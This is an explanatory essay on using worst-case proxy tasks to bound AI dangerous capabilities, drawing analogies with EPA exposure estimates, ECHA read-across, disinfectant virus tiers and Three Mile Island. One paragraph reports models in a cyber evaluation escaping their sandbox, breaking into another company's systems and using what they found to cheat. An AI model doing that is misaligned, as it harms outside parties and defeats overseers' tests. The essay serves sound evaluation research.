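# Worst-case proxy tasks: when one test can bound the danger of a family of AI capabilities

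## Why evaluators test a stand-in for the real danger

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to judge how much risk its AI posed by automating research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Its evaluators tested the AI only on AI research and the software engineering that goes with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company understands AI research best and uses it as an "early proxy" for the other fields.

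A proxy task is one that evaluators can run safely in place of one they cannot. They use it to draw conclusions about a hazard family, the full set of harmful tasks or outcomes they are assessing. Anthropic's compliance framework prioritizes four broad families: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI, and automated research in key fields. Each contains far more than anyone could test. Most proxies give an indication of how dangerous a family is, while a bounding proxy would set a limit on danger that no member of the family exceeds. The difference matters because developers rely on proxies when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

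### From threat model to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted harmfully on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the procedure behind the large developers' safety policies. Evaluators identify the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks to estimate its ability to do so, and then try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes an action such as holding back the release or stopping training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model does badly, the developer takes no action and assumes, often without saying so, that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability.

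One of Anthropic's biological trials went through every stage. It began from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which routes and with what help. This threat model described an individual or small group with modest resources who hoped an AI model would help them get a known chemical or biological weapon. In a paper exercise, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Claude. The other group had Claude with its safeguards removed, since a model may refuse questions it is able to answer. Removing safeguards is a simple form of elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training.

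Staff at the consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This ratio measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The result was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. The company still placed Opus 4 under its stronger protections, which include automatic filters on conversations and tighter security for the model itself, because it no longer felt comfortable ruling out the need for them. It kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, under lighter protections.

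So the decision required judgment as well as the number. Anthropic gave the 63% score a range of 13 percentage points either way, and the top of that range is about 3.0 times the same control score, which is above the threshold. However, every participant ran into critical failures.

The word "threshold" can mean either a score on a test or the policy statement that the score is supposed to represent. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level for cybersecurity contains no test score. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Evaluators must choose tasks and a pass mark that they think correspond to this definition, and they must do the same for each other level. For example,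 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one set of evaluations for "High" biological capability and another for "Critical".

Developers also want warning about models they have not yet trained. Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluators looking for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous one, and designing proxy tasks for them. If a model shows these precursors, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions. The plan works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability, in time and computing power, is large enough for somebody to notice and react.

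### Why not test the real thing

Some of the real tasks are crimes or would cause disasters, so evaluators cannot run them. For example, evaluators cannot release a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work, or have a model attack a working power grid. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so after recent containment failures.

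The best known of those failures happened during an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 the company disclosed that models in the evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Because a realistic proxy for a cyber attack can become a real one, evaluators have a reason to keep some distance between the test and the danger it stands for, even though this makes the test less realistic.

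Cyber ranges illustrate the compromise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has experts build simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses, and a model tries to work its way from first access to the final target. AISI acknowledged that, as of July 2026, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company engaged in sensitive research and has automated protection, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. In that respect, taking over such a network is easier than taking over a company with an alert security staff.

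Even these substitutes take time and money. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Running it was much cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run by one model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Trials with human participants are harder to repeat for every new model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had not rerun the planning trial and reported the earlier result for Opus 4 instead. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked researchers to find out whether evaluators could use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones, or even to predict the important capability levels directly.

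There are also too many tasks to test them all. Anthropic worries about AI automating research in fields from robotics to energy to cyberwarfare, each of which contains thousands of problems. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and no evaluator will get permission to attack them one by one. Even with unlimited money and looser laws, evaluators would have to choose which tasks to run, and people would argue about the ones left out.

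The choice of proxy can change how dangerous a model appears. Writing a laboratory protocol and carrying one out are both proxies for making a weapon, but CSIS cites studies of each with different results. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other was a trial in which 153 participants did the practical work in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole sequence.

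### Policies need an upper limit, and tests supply a lower one

Many developers' safety policies consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to pause, add safeguards or tighten security if a model reaches a given level of capability. To go ahead without these measures, the developer must be able to claim that the model is below that level, which is a claim about the most the model can do. For example, Anthropic wrote in February that its case for low risk from automated research "relies on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.6".

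A successful test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. For a single task, let *c* be the best score a determined user could get out of the model, *s* the score the evaluators got, and *T* the score that counts as dangerous. Luck aside, *s* cannot be higher than *c*, so if *s* reaches *T*, *c* does too. If *s* falls short, *c* may still be above *T*. To show that *c* is below *T*, the evaluators also need to know *g*, the most that better elicitation could add to *s*, and *s* + *g* must be less than *T*. The test that produced *s* does not measure *g*.

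AISI's results give a sense of how large *g* might be. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, a simulated attack with 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. If its true success rate was 30%, a team that could run only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes.

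AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI added that the models could probably do more than it had seen, since better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. It had not measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

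An evaluation can rule a dangerous capability in, by showing that a model has it, or rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network in all 12 attempts, which rules in the ability to take over that particular network. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger protections was a rule-out. Ruling in also becomes difficult when the conclusion extends beyond the test. A fault in Zero Energy's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

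Passing a test designed to rule out a capability does not show that a model has it. The designer of one of Anthropic's internal suites of AI research tasks set a threshold of 0.6, above which the suite could no longer show that a model fell short of an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic did not conclude that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, and relied on other evidence for reassurance, including a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Because of this limitation, Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests, on which a strong performance would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

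A developer that claims to have ruled out a danger needs an argument as well as test scores. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic makes roughly this kind of argument about automated research. It reasons that because AI research is the best available proxy and Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate it, the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any key field is very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the argument in May. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. An equally weak case could lead to a false conclusion about the next model. OpenAI has since adopted safety cases as well, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass a safety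 review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### The position in late 2026

By the end of 2026 developers were finding it harder to rule dangers out, though not equally in every family. In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, then unreleased. Its November system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. It also says that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Google could not rule out various thresholds for its own new model either, as thezvi noted in October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The change was smaller in biology. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before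 release, including a version with no biological safeguards, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in capability. In September Anthropic was still ruling some dangers out. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and reports no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own research that it could credit to AI.

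## What makes a proxy a bound, and three meanings of "worst case"

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar problem with chemicals. It cannot measure how much of a pollutant each resident of a town swallows, but it may need to know that nobody swallows a dangerous amount. The EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992) address this with a "bounding estimate", a figure higher than the exposure of the most exposed person in the population. In its current glossary, the EPA describes such estimates as useful for stating that exposures are "not greater than" a given value. A bounding proxy is meant to support the same kind of statement about what an AI model can do.

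### The ordering assumption

Let *M* be the model, *F* the hazard family, *h* any task in *F*, and *b* the proxy. Write *p*(*M*,*h*) for the quantity that evaluators want to limit, such as the chance that *M* completes *h* when a determined user gets the best out of it. Then *b* is a bounding proxy for *F* if

*p*(*M*,*h*) ≤ *p*(*M*,*b*) for every *h* in *F*.

This is the ordering assumption. If it holds, and evaluators can show that *p*(*M*,*b*) is no higher than a limit *L*, then *p*(*M*,*h*) is no higher than *L* for every task *h* in the family *F*, including tasks nobody has run. For example, if a model completes *b* at most 3% of the time, it completes each task in *F* at most 3% of the time.

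Running the test helps show that *p*(*M*,*b*) is below *L*, once evaluators have allowed for better elicitation. The conclusion also needs the ordering assumption, which the test does not support because the evaluators have not run the tasks in *F*. They have to defend the assumption in some other way, such as by analysing what the tasks require or comparing the ones that are safe enough to try.

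A single exception breaks the bound, but if evaluators think that some tasks might exceed *b* by up to *m* percentage points, they can still claim a limit of *L* + *m*.

A proxy can track a danger perfectly without bounding it. Suppose models always complete the harmful task exactly twice as often as the proxy. Proxy scores would then rank models by danger correctly, but a model that scored 4% would succeed at the harmful task 8% of the time. Evaluators could correct for the factor of two if they knew it, but they usually have no way to learn it. Conversely, if a model completes *b* 3% of the time and the tasks in *F* anywhere from 0% to 3% of the time, *b* is a poor predictor of any one task but a valid bound on all of them.

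*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines proxy tasks as feasible tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. It calls the tasks adequate if a model's failure to beat the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern. Only the adequacy condition describes a bound. In the paper's example, a model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. Goemans and colleagues would accept these challenges either because they resemble necessary steps in the attack or because they strongly predict success at it. Resemblance to a necessary step could support a bound, but strong prediction supports one only if the threshold is low enough to allow for prediction error.

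### Three ways to build a bounding proxy

The most direct way is to rank the members of the family and test the one at the top, the worst-case member. A developer that uses biological tests to cover chemical weapons as well relies on such a ranking. If the ranking is right, the ordering assumption is true by definition, so the hard part is getting the ranking right. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning the scenarios that call for the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI cannot help with those, they consider another area of high concern unlikely. That conclusion is weaker than a bound, which allows no exceptions. If nobody is allowed to run the top-ranked task, evaluators also need a safe version that is no harder for the model than the real one.

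A necessary-step proxy avoids the ranking. If nobody can complete *h* without completing *b*, every success at *h* includes a success at *b*, so *p*(*M*,*h*) cannot exceed *p*(*M*,*b*). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a small proof of this type. If a system cannot tell two situations apart, and no response is correct for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. For example, a program that cannot distinguish an edible mushroom from its poisonous lookalike cannot give reliable advice about both, whatever other information it has about mushrooms.

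Evaluators can rarely prove that a harmful task requires the capability a proxy tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which concerns AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own, proposes drawing a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows for "dependencies or influences" between them. Only the dependencies can support a bound. If skill at writing code merely makes a form of sabotage easier, a model that writes bad code might still find another way to do it. The tested capability must also be necessary on every route to the harm. If there are two routes, evaluators need to show that the model fails a necessary step on each, and that a human accomplice could not do the missing step for it.

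An envelope is an artificial case built from the worst value of each feature found anywhere in the family. The EPA's version starts from the formula for a person's average daily dose over a lifetime:

dose = (*C* × *IR* × *ED*) / (*BW* × *AT*)

Here *C* is the concentration of the chemical, *IR* the rate at which the person takes it in, *ED* the duration of the exposure, *BW* body weight, and *AT* the period over which the assessor averages, in this case a lifetime. For what the EPA calls a theoretical upper bounding estimate, the assessor combines the highest concentration and intake with the lowest body weight. The result may describe a person who does not exist, such as a very small adult who drinks more water than anyone else in town, all from the most contaminated well. The estimate is still an upper bound, because every real resident's exposure falls below it. According to the EPA,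 the assessor need not set every variable to its limit, as long as the estimate is clearly higher than the real exposures.

Evaluators could build an envelope for cyber attacks by giving one practice network the weakest version of each defence found on any network in the family. If a model could not take over that network, and weakening a defence never makes an attack harder, then the model could not take over any other network in the family. Evaluators need to check both conditions. The EPA's estimate likewise depends on knowing the true limits of the variables, so it is not a bound if the assessor has missed the dirtiest well.

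In ordinary speech, all three constructions might be called a "worst case". The EPA noted in 1992 that people had defined the term loosely and inconsistently. It recommended using it for a hypothetical situation in which everything that could plausibly increase exposure does so. This is close to an envelope, and the resulting exposure will usually be somewhat higher than any that occurs in a specific population. "Reasonable worst case" is easier to misread, because the EPA's glossary defines it as an exposure above the 90th percentile but below the 98th, so at least 2% of the population may be worse off than the "worst case".

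### Tests that are easy to mistake for bounds

Evaluators learn about the typical task from a representative sample, and the typical task may be harmless. Suppose a model can do ten of the 1,000 tasks in a family. Evaluators who pick 20 at random have about an 82% chance of missing all ten, in which case they would accurately report that the model failed every task they tried. To use the sample as a bound, they would need a reason to believe that the other 980 tasks are no easier than the 20 they tested.

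Medical researchers use surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A trial might track blood pressure instead of waiting years for strokes. The surrogate is meant to show whether a treatment is likely to help, and researchers judge it by how well changes in it predict changes in the outcome. They don't treat a blood pressure reading as an upper limit on a patient's risk of stroke. The EPA allows a similar substitution when it estimates farm workers' exposure to pesticides. It assumes that exposure depends more on how workers apply a pesticide than on the chemical's properties, so it uses data on one product to fill gaps for another. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

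Early-warning tests look for precursor capabilities, and some of them can also serve as bounding proxies. If a model must acquire the precursor before it can become dangerous, failing the test rules the danger out. But a bounding proxy can be valid even if models begin to pass it on the same day they become dangerous, in which case it gives no warning. A precursor that usually appears a year before the danger would make a useful alarm but not a bound, because some models might become dangerous before acquiring it.

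### Which task is worst depends on the claim

The formula does not specify what *p* measures, and changing the measure can change which task ranks highest. Similarly, the EPA found that the people with the highest exposure to a chemical need not have the highest dose or risk, since people absorb different amounts and some are more susceptible than others.

An AI developer might want to make any of three claims about a family of capabilities. The claim that the model can do none of the tasks requires testing the one it would manage first, which is generally the easiest. The claim that the harm will not exceed a certain level requires testing the most damaging task, and the claim that a safeguard is enough requires testing the task that strains it most. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives separate examples for a system that is not capable of serious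 harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and for a system that is capable of it but restricted. A developer with a restricted system may already have conceded that the model can do the task, so it has to test the restriction. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes doing this by having testers look for strategies that users or AI systems could use to get around the controls, then designing the proxy tasks from those strategies.

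The table shows an invented family of three tasks, A, B and C. Damage is in arbitrary units, and the safeguard is a filter that stops some share of attempts. The last two columns are products of the earlier figures, assuming the filter is equally likely to stop attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed. The bottom row is an envelope made from the worst value in each of the first three columns of figures.

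| Task | Success rate | Damage if it succeeds | Attempts the safeguard catches | Average damage per attempt, no safeguard | Average damage per attempt, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 | 99% | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 15% | 10 | 97% | 1.5 | 0.045 |
| C | 6% | 100 | 80% | 6 | 1.2 |
| Envelope | 15% | 1,000 | 80% | 150 | 30 |

B is the worst task for a claim about what the model can do, A for a claim about damage, and C for a claim about the safeguard. Suppose the developer's policy treats a success rate of 5% as dangerous, and its evaluators test only A because it sounds the most frightening. They find a success rate of 2% and report that the model is below the threshold. But the model exceeds the threshold on both tasks they skipped, and it succeeds more than seven times as often on B as on A.

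The developer might care most about average damage, which combines the columns. By that measure, task A is worst without the safeguard and task C is worst with it, because the filter stops nearly every attempt at A but lets through one in five attempts at C. So adding a safeguard can change which task evaluators should test.

None of these orderings covers the total harm from the family. If a family contains 100 tasks, each with an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries them all has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The EPA allows for this kind of accumulation when it decides that a route by which a chemical reaches people is too minor to pursue. The route must be negligible compared with the others, or so far below the level of concern that it would remain trivial after adding the rest. An evaluator with a bound on each task would have to do a similar calculation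 before drawing conclusions about an attacker who makes thousands of attempts.

### Why passing proves less than failing

Suppose the developer that treats a 5% success rate as dangerous has a valid bounding proxy. If the model's true success rate on the proxy is 3%, every task in the family is below the threshold. If the rate is 40%, the tasks in the family could have success rates anywhere from 0% to 40%, so the proxy can't show how many of them, if any, are dangerous.

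According to the EPA, a bounding estimate can rule out a pathway but cannot show that the pathway is significant, and nobody should present it as an estimate of actual exposure. The EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), which replaced the 1992 document, keep the same procedure. The assessor can stop if even a worst-case scenario poses no risk, and typically studies the scenario more closely if it exceeds the screening value.

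Showing that a model does have a capability requires a different kind of proxy. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a proxy test "sound" when every output that passes it also achieves the real goal. A bounding proxy needs the converse: every output that would achieve the harm must also pass the test. Raising the pass mark keeps a sound test sound because fewer outputs get through, while lowering it keeps a bounding test a bound because more do. An evaluator trying to rule out a danger should therefore count a partial success as a pass, but one trying to prove that the model is dangerous should not.

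Passing a necessary-step proxy proves very little, because a program that can distinguish the two mushrooms may still give terrible advice about both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* makes the general point that telling two cases apart does not guarantee a correct answer to either. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) points out that a system may also pass by exploiting statistical regularities in the proxy task, in which case its score will look the same as that of a system with the real capability.

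Failures need checking too, because a test that nobody could pass does not bound anything. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined tasks from a benchmark for AI agents that use a computer's command line, including tasks with a recorded success rate of 0%. Some of these may have been genuinely hard, but others may have scored 0% because the grading program was faulty or the agent could not reach the environment, and the success rate alone could not distinguish these cases.

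Because a pass removes the bound, an argument that relies on the bound may not hold for long. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a sample safety case for a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The case rests on three arguments, one of which is that the agent lacks an ability it would need to deliberately sabotage its employer's code. An accompanying note already states that this argument is expected to be dropped from any future version.

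### What overestimation costs

Evaluators can make the ordering assumption safer by choosing an easier proxy. In an extreme case, they could use "write a working program" as the proxy for every cyber attack that involves writing one. It would be hard to dispute that a model unable to do this is also unable to carry out the attacks. But every current model can write a working program, so the test couldn't rule out the attacks for any of them. In general, the more confident evaluators are that a proxy is easier than every task in the family, the larger the gap in difficulty is likely to be, and the sooner models that aren't dangerous will pass it.

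Cautious assumptions also multiply, so three factors that are each twice too high give an answer eight times too high. In the table, the envelope puts average damage with the safeguard at 30 units per attempt, which is 25 times the 1.2 units caused by the worst real task. The envelope is too high because no single task has B's success rate, A's damage and C's chance of getting past the filter. In real cases, a high value for one feature often comes with a low value for another. The EPA's example is someone painting the rooms of a house, who may breathe less deeply or stop sooner if the fumes get strong enough. An envelope that combines the strongest fumes, the deepest breathing and the longest job leaves out these reactions.

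Choosing the wrong time period can also inflate a bound. The EPA imagines 100 rooms, half with none of a pollutant and half with concentrations of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50. If one person stays in each room, the most exposed person gets 50. If people move between rooms at random, everyone's long-term average is 12.75. A bound of 50 would still hold for that average, but it would be nearly four times too high.

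An inflated bound can lead an AI developer to delay a release, add safeguards the model did not need, or run another round of more realistic tests. The EPA accepts similar extra work as part of its method. Its assessors start with a crude estimate, drop whatever raises no concern under it, and focus on the rest, although the 2019 guidelines warn that refining an assessment "can require considerable time and effort". AI evaluators can likewise start with an easy proxy and move to harder, more realistic ones only if the model succeeds. Some overestimation is worthwhile in any case. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because attackers may have better tools or data than the evaluators did, and *Safety Cases* suggests testing easier versions of a dangerous task to see how far the model falls short of the real one.

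An underestimate is worse when people take it for a bound, because they stop investigating. In comments to the EPA, the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2022) criticised a screening method for communities next to industrial sites. The agency would ask for no further evidence if the method found "no unreasonable risk", apparently because it considered the method conservative. EDF granted that some of the method's factors might be conservative, but argued that the method still underestimated the overall risk. This was partly because the agency had left out important routes of exposure, and cautious figures for the other routes do not account for exposure through the missing ones.

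## How other fields let one case stand for many

Regulators and planners in other fields also have to draw conclusions about cases they cannot test. The European Union's chemicals agency lets companies apply test results for one substance to another. The EPA lets manufacturers claim that a disinfectant works on a virus they have never tested it against. American nuclear regulators once concentrated on the break of a huge cooling pipe because they believed a plant that could survive it could cope with smaller accidents. The British government used influenza as the basis for its pandemic planning.

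All of these fields needed an ordering assumption. The chemical and disinfectant regulators state the assumption and accept it only under certain conditions. The nuclear and pandemic planners largely took it for granted, and official inquiries criticised them for this after things went wrong.

### Reading across from a more toxic chemical

Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that registers a chemical must supply information about its hazards, some of which comes from giving animals repeated doses for weeks or months. To avoid unnecessary animal tests, the company may predict the result for an untested chemical (the target) from a test on a similar one (the source). Regulators call this read-across. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) decides whether to accept the prediction, and its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) explains how its experts decide.

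A company may predict that the target will have the same effect as the source, or it may claim a worst case, meaning that it expects the target's effect to be weaker than the source's. The family is then the set of target chemicals, and the company has to rank them for one property at a time, such as skin irritation or the damage from 90 days of repeated doses.

The chemicals must have similar structures, and the company must also explain how the differences between them change the strength of the effect. It might show that the body absorbs less of the target, or that some feature of the source makes it more potent. The company needs this explanation to support a worst-case claim, because similarity alone suggests only that the two effects will be close, and the target's effect could as easily be a little stronger as a little weaker. By default, ECHA also rejects a prediction that extends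 a regular pattern in the data without a mechanism to explain the pattern.

An appendix to ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* gives an invented example with four chemicals. A table shows the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, at which each chemical had an effect in animals, so a lower figure means a more toxic chemical.

| Chemical | 28-day study | 90-day study |
|---|---|---|
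| A | 100 | 30 |
| B | 300 | not done |
| C | 380 | not done |
| D | 350 | 150 |

A, B and D block the same receptor in the body. C shares the relevant structure, and laboratory evidence suggests that it acts in the same way, about as strongly as D. The body absorbs A five times as fast as the others and so takes in more of it. The company therefore proposes to use A's 90-day result for B and C, and to classify both as if they were as hazardous as A. Faster absorption explains why A should be the most hazardous, and the 28-day studies support this, since A had an effect at a third of B's dose or less. ECHA does not say whether it would accept the claim. If B and C turned out to resemble D after 90 days, A's figure of 30 would be five times too cautious for them.

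For a claim like this, ECHA's experts assess 11 elements. They check what each chemical and its impurities are, how the structures are alike and different, how those structures explain the predicted pattern, whether existing studies agree with it, whether the source study is reliable, and whether the company chose its chemicals fairly. They also check which compounds the animal's body is exposed to, whether these act through a common mechanism, and how the mechanism explains differences in strength. They then look for other compounds and other toxic effects that could change the ranking. Each element gets a score from 1 to 5, and in general every score must be at least 3, so a convincing mechanism can't make up for an unidentified impurity.

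Much of this work is a search for exceptions. In another of ECHA's examples, a company assumes that toxicity depends on how much of a chemical the body absorbs. It makes a seemingly cautious prediction of B's toxicity from that of A, which the body absorbs most readily. ECHA warns that the prediction may be too low because the body quickly converts B into two other compounds that the company has not considered. In another case, a chemical damages nerves, as its relatives do, but also shrinks the thymus, an organ of the immune system, at the highest dose in a 28-day study. Nobody knows why, and a longer study might reveal immune damage at lower doses.

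Ranking chemicals by a plausible mechanism can also give the wrong order of harm. ECHA describes four chemicals, A to D, that enzymes in a laboratory mixture convert into toxic products. The enzymes convert A fastest and D slowest. In the animal studies, D did more damage than C, even though its slow conversion suggested that it would be the least harmful of the four.

ECHA's experts also ask whether the company left out similar chemicals whose data would have raised the estimate, and whether it used the study that gives the greatest cause for concern. *Discussion of overall results and learnings*, from the Nordic Council of Ministers, reviews several groupings of chemicals and finds that the reasons for including some substances and excluding others were often poor. Some groupings excluded a substance because nobody had registered it under REACH or because it had a different use, although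 neither fact affects its toxicity. Reports on the groupings also often omitted impurities, which can make up as much as 20% of what regulators count as a single chemical.

If a company cannot justify its ordering, ECHA usually rejects the proposal before anyone relies on it. One company appealed and lost, and ECHA's Board of Appeal said that registrants should explain how and why similar structures lead to similar properties (ECHA, *Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying read-across*).

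European authorities have also used read-across to show that a chemical is dangerous. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers, they identified isobutylparaben as a substance of very high concern partly by reading across from butylparaben. This use depends on the two chemicals being alike, because evidence that a more toxic relative is dangerous would not have been enough.

### Testing a disinfectant on a harder virus

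When a new virus starts to spread, hospitals want to know which disinfectants kill it. Manufacturers may be unable to buy samples of the virus, and standard test methods may not exist yet. Even with test results, changing an existing US registration can take a year or more, according to the National Law Review. The EPA's *Guidance to Registrants* (2016) offers a quicker route by letting a company rely on tests against viruses that are harder to kill.

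The EPA takes its ranking from the Spaulding classification, which orders microorganisms by their resistance to disinfectants. Enveloped viruses are the easiest to kill because most disinfectants readily damage their fatty outer layer, called the envelope, and a virus with a damaged envelope can no longer infect anyone. Other viruses have no envelope, and a tough protein shell protects them. Among these, larger viruses are more vulnerable than smaller ones.

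| Type of new virus | Examples | What the product must already have EPA approval to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Enveloped | Coronaviruses, influenza A | One non-enveloped virus, large or small |
| Large non-enveloped (50–100 nanometres) | Rotavirus, adenoviruses | One small non-enveloped virus |
| Small non-enveloped (under 50 nanometres) | Rhinovirus, enterovirus D68 | Two small non-enveloped viruses from different families |

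Here the family is every virus in a tier, and the quantity to limit is how much virus survives the disinfectant. The assumption is that more of a harder-to-kill virus survives than of an easier one. The bottom row is different because the EPA knows of no tier that is harder to kill than small non-enveloped viruses. A company with a new virus of this type has no harder tier to test, so the EPA asks for two successes instead of one. Two successes are good evidence, but a third virus in the same tier could still be more resistant than both, so the EPA is relying on a small sample here instead of a bound.

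Blackburn (2020), in *Emerging Pathogens Workgroup*, illustrates the rules with an imaginary product called Imitation Oxide, which the EPA has approved against influenza A, rotavirus and rhinovirus. The product qualifies for new enveloped viruses and new large non-enveloped ones, but not for new small non-enveloped ones, because rhinovirus is the only small non-enveloped virus on its label. The influenza A approval does not help the product qualify, because success against an enveloped virus cannot support a claim about any new virus, even another enveloped one.

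A company can get its claim approved before an outbreak, but it can use the claim only after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the World Organisation for Animal Health has identified the virus, which allows companies to place it in a tier. The virus must also be able to spread through contaminated surfaces, and one of these bodies or the EPA must have recommended disinfecting them. The company may then make the claim on its website or in technical literature, but not on the product label. It must tell customers to follow the directions for the harder-to-kill virus, and it normally has to stop making the claim within 24 months.

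The approval also lapses if evidence shows that the product fails against any pathogen in an easier tier. Such a failure would contradict the ordering for that product, so the EPA does not wait for a failure against the new virus.

Officials had used the same reasoning before the policy existed. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015, no registered disinfectant's label mentioned Ebola, an enveloped virus. The CDC advised people cleaning aircraft to choose a hospital disinfectant labeled as effective against a non-enveloped virus, such as norovirus or poliovirus.

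The EPA first activated the 2016 policy on 29 January 2020, for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. On 5 March it published List N, its list of disinfectants for use against the virus. Blackburn reports that the list began with about 90 products and had more than 500 by October. CleanLink's *EPA Extends EVP Guidance For COVID-19* reports that about 400 products had been added with claims of this kind after more than a year. The policy was therefore useful to manufacturers. There was reason to expect the products to work because coronaviruses are enveloped and each product had already succeeded against something tougher. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the EPA later activated the policy for hantavirus, which is also enveloped.

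The claim covers only what a chemical does to a virus on a hard surface when somebody follows the instructions. Disinfecting a table, for example, does nothing about coronaviruses in the air. The ranking also doesn't help someone who wipes the table dry too soon, and one of the changes Blackburn raised for discussion was to give every product a single contact time, long enough for the hardest organism to kill. Nor does the ranking measure how contagious or deadly a virus is.

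### The largest pipe break at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and the core overheated and was severely damaged. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced part of the problem to engineers asking what the worst possible equipment failure was, though it considered the question a natural one. Regulators and the industry studied the break of a huge cooling pipe with great care and used it in designing plants. They became preoccupied with large breaks and came to believe that if they could control these, they did not need to analyse "less important" accidents.

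The family was the set of accidents that could deprive a reactor of cooling, and larger breaks were assumed to be more dangerous than smaller ones. This assumption had some physical basis, because water escapes faster through a bigger hole. A plant that can replace water quickly enough after the largest break should also be able to do so after a smaller one, if the equipment runs as intended.

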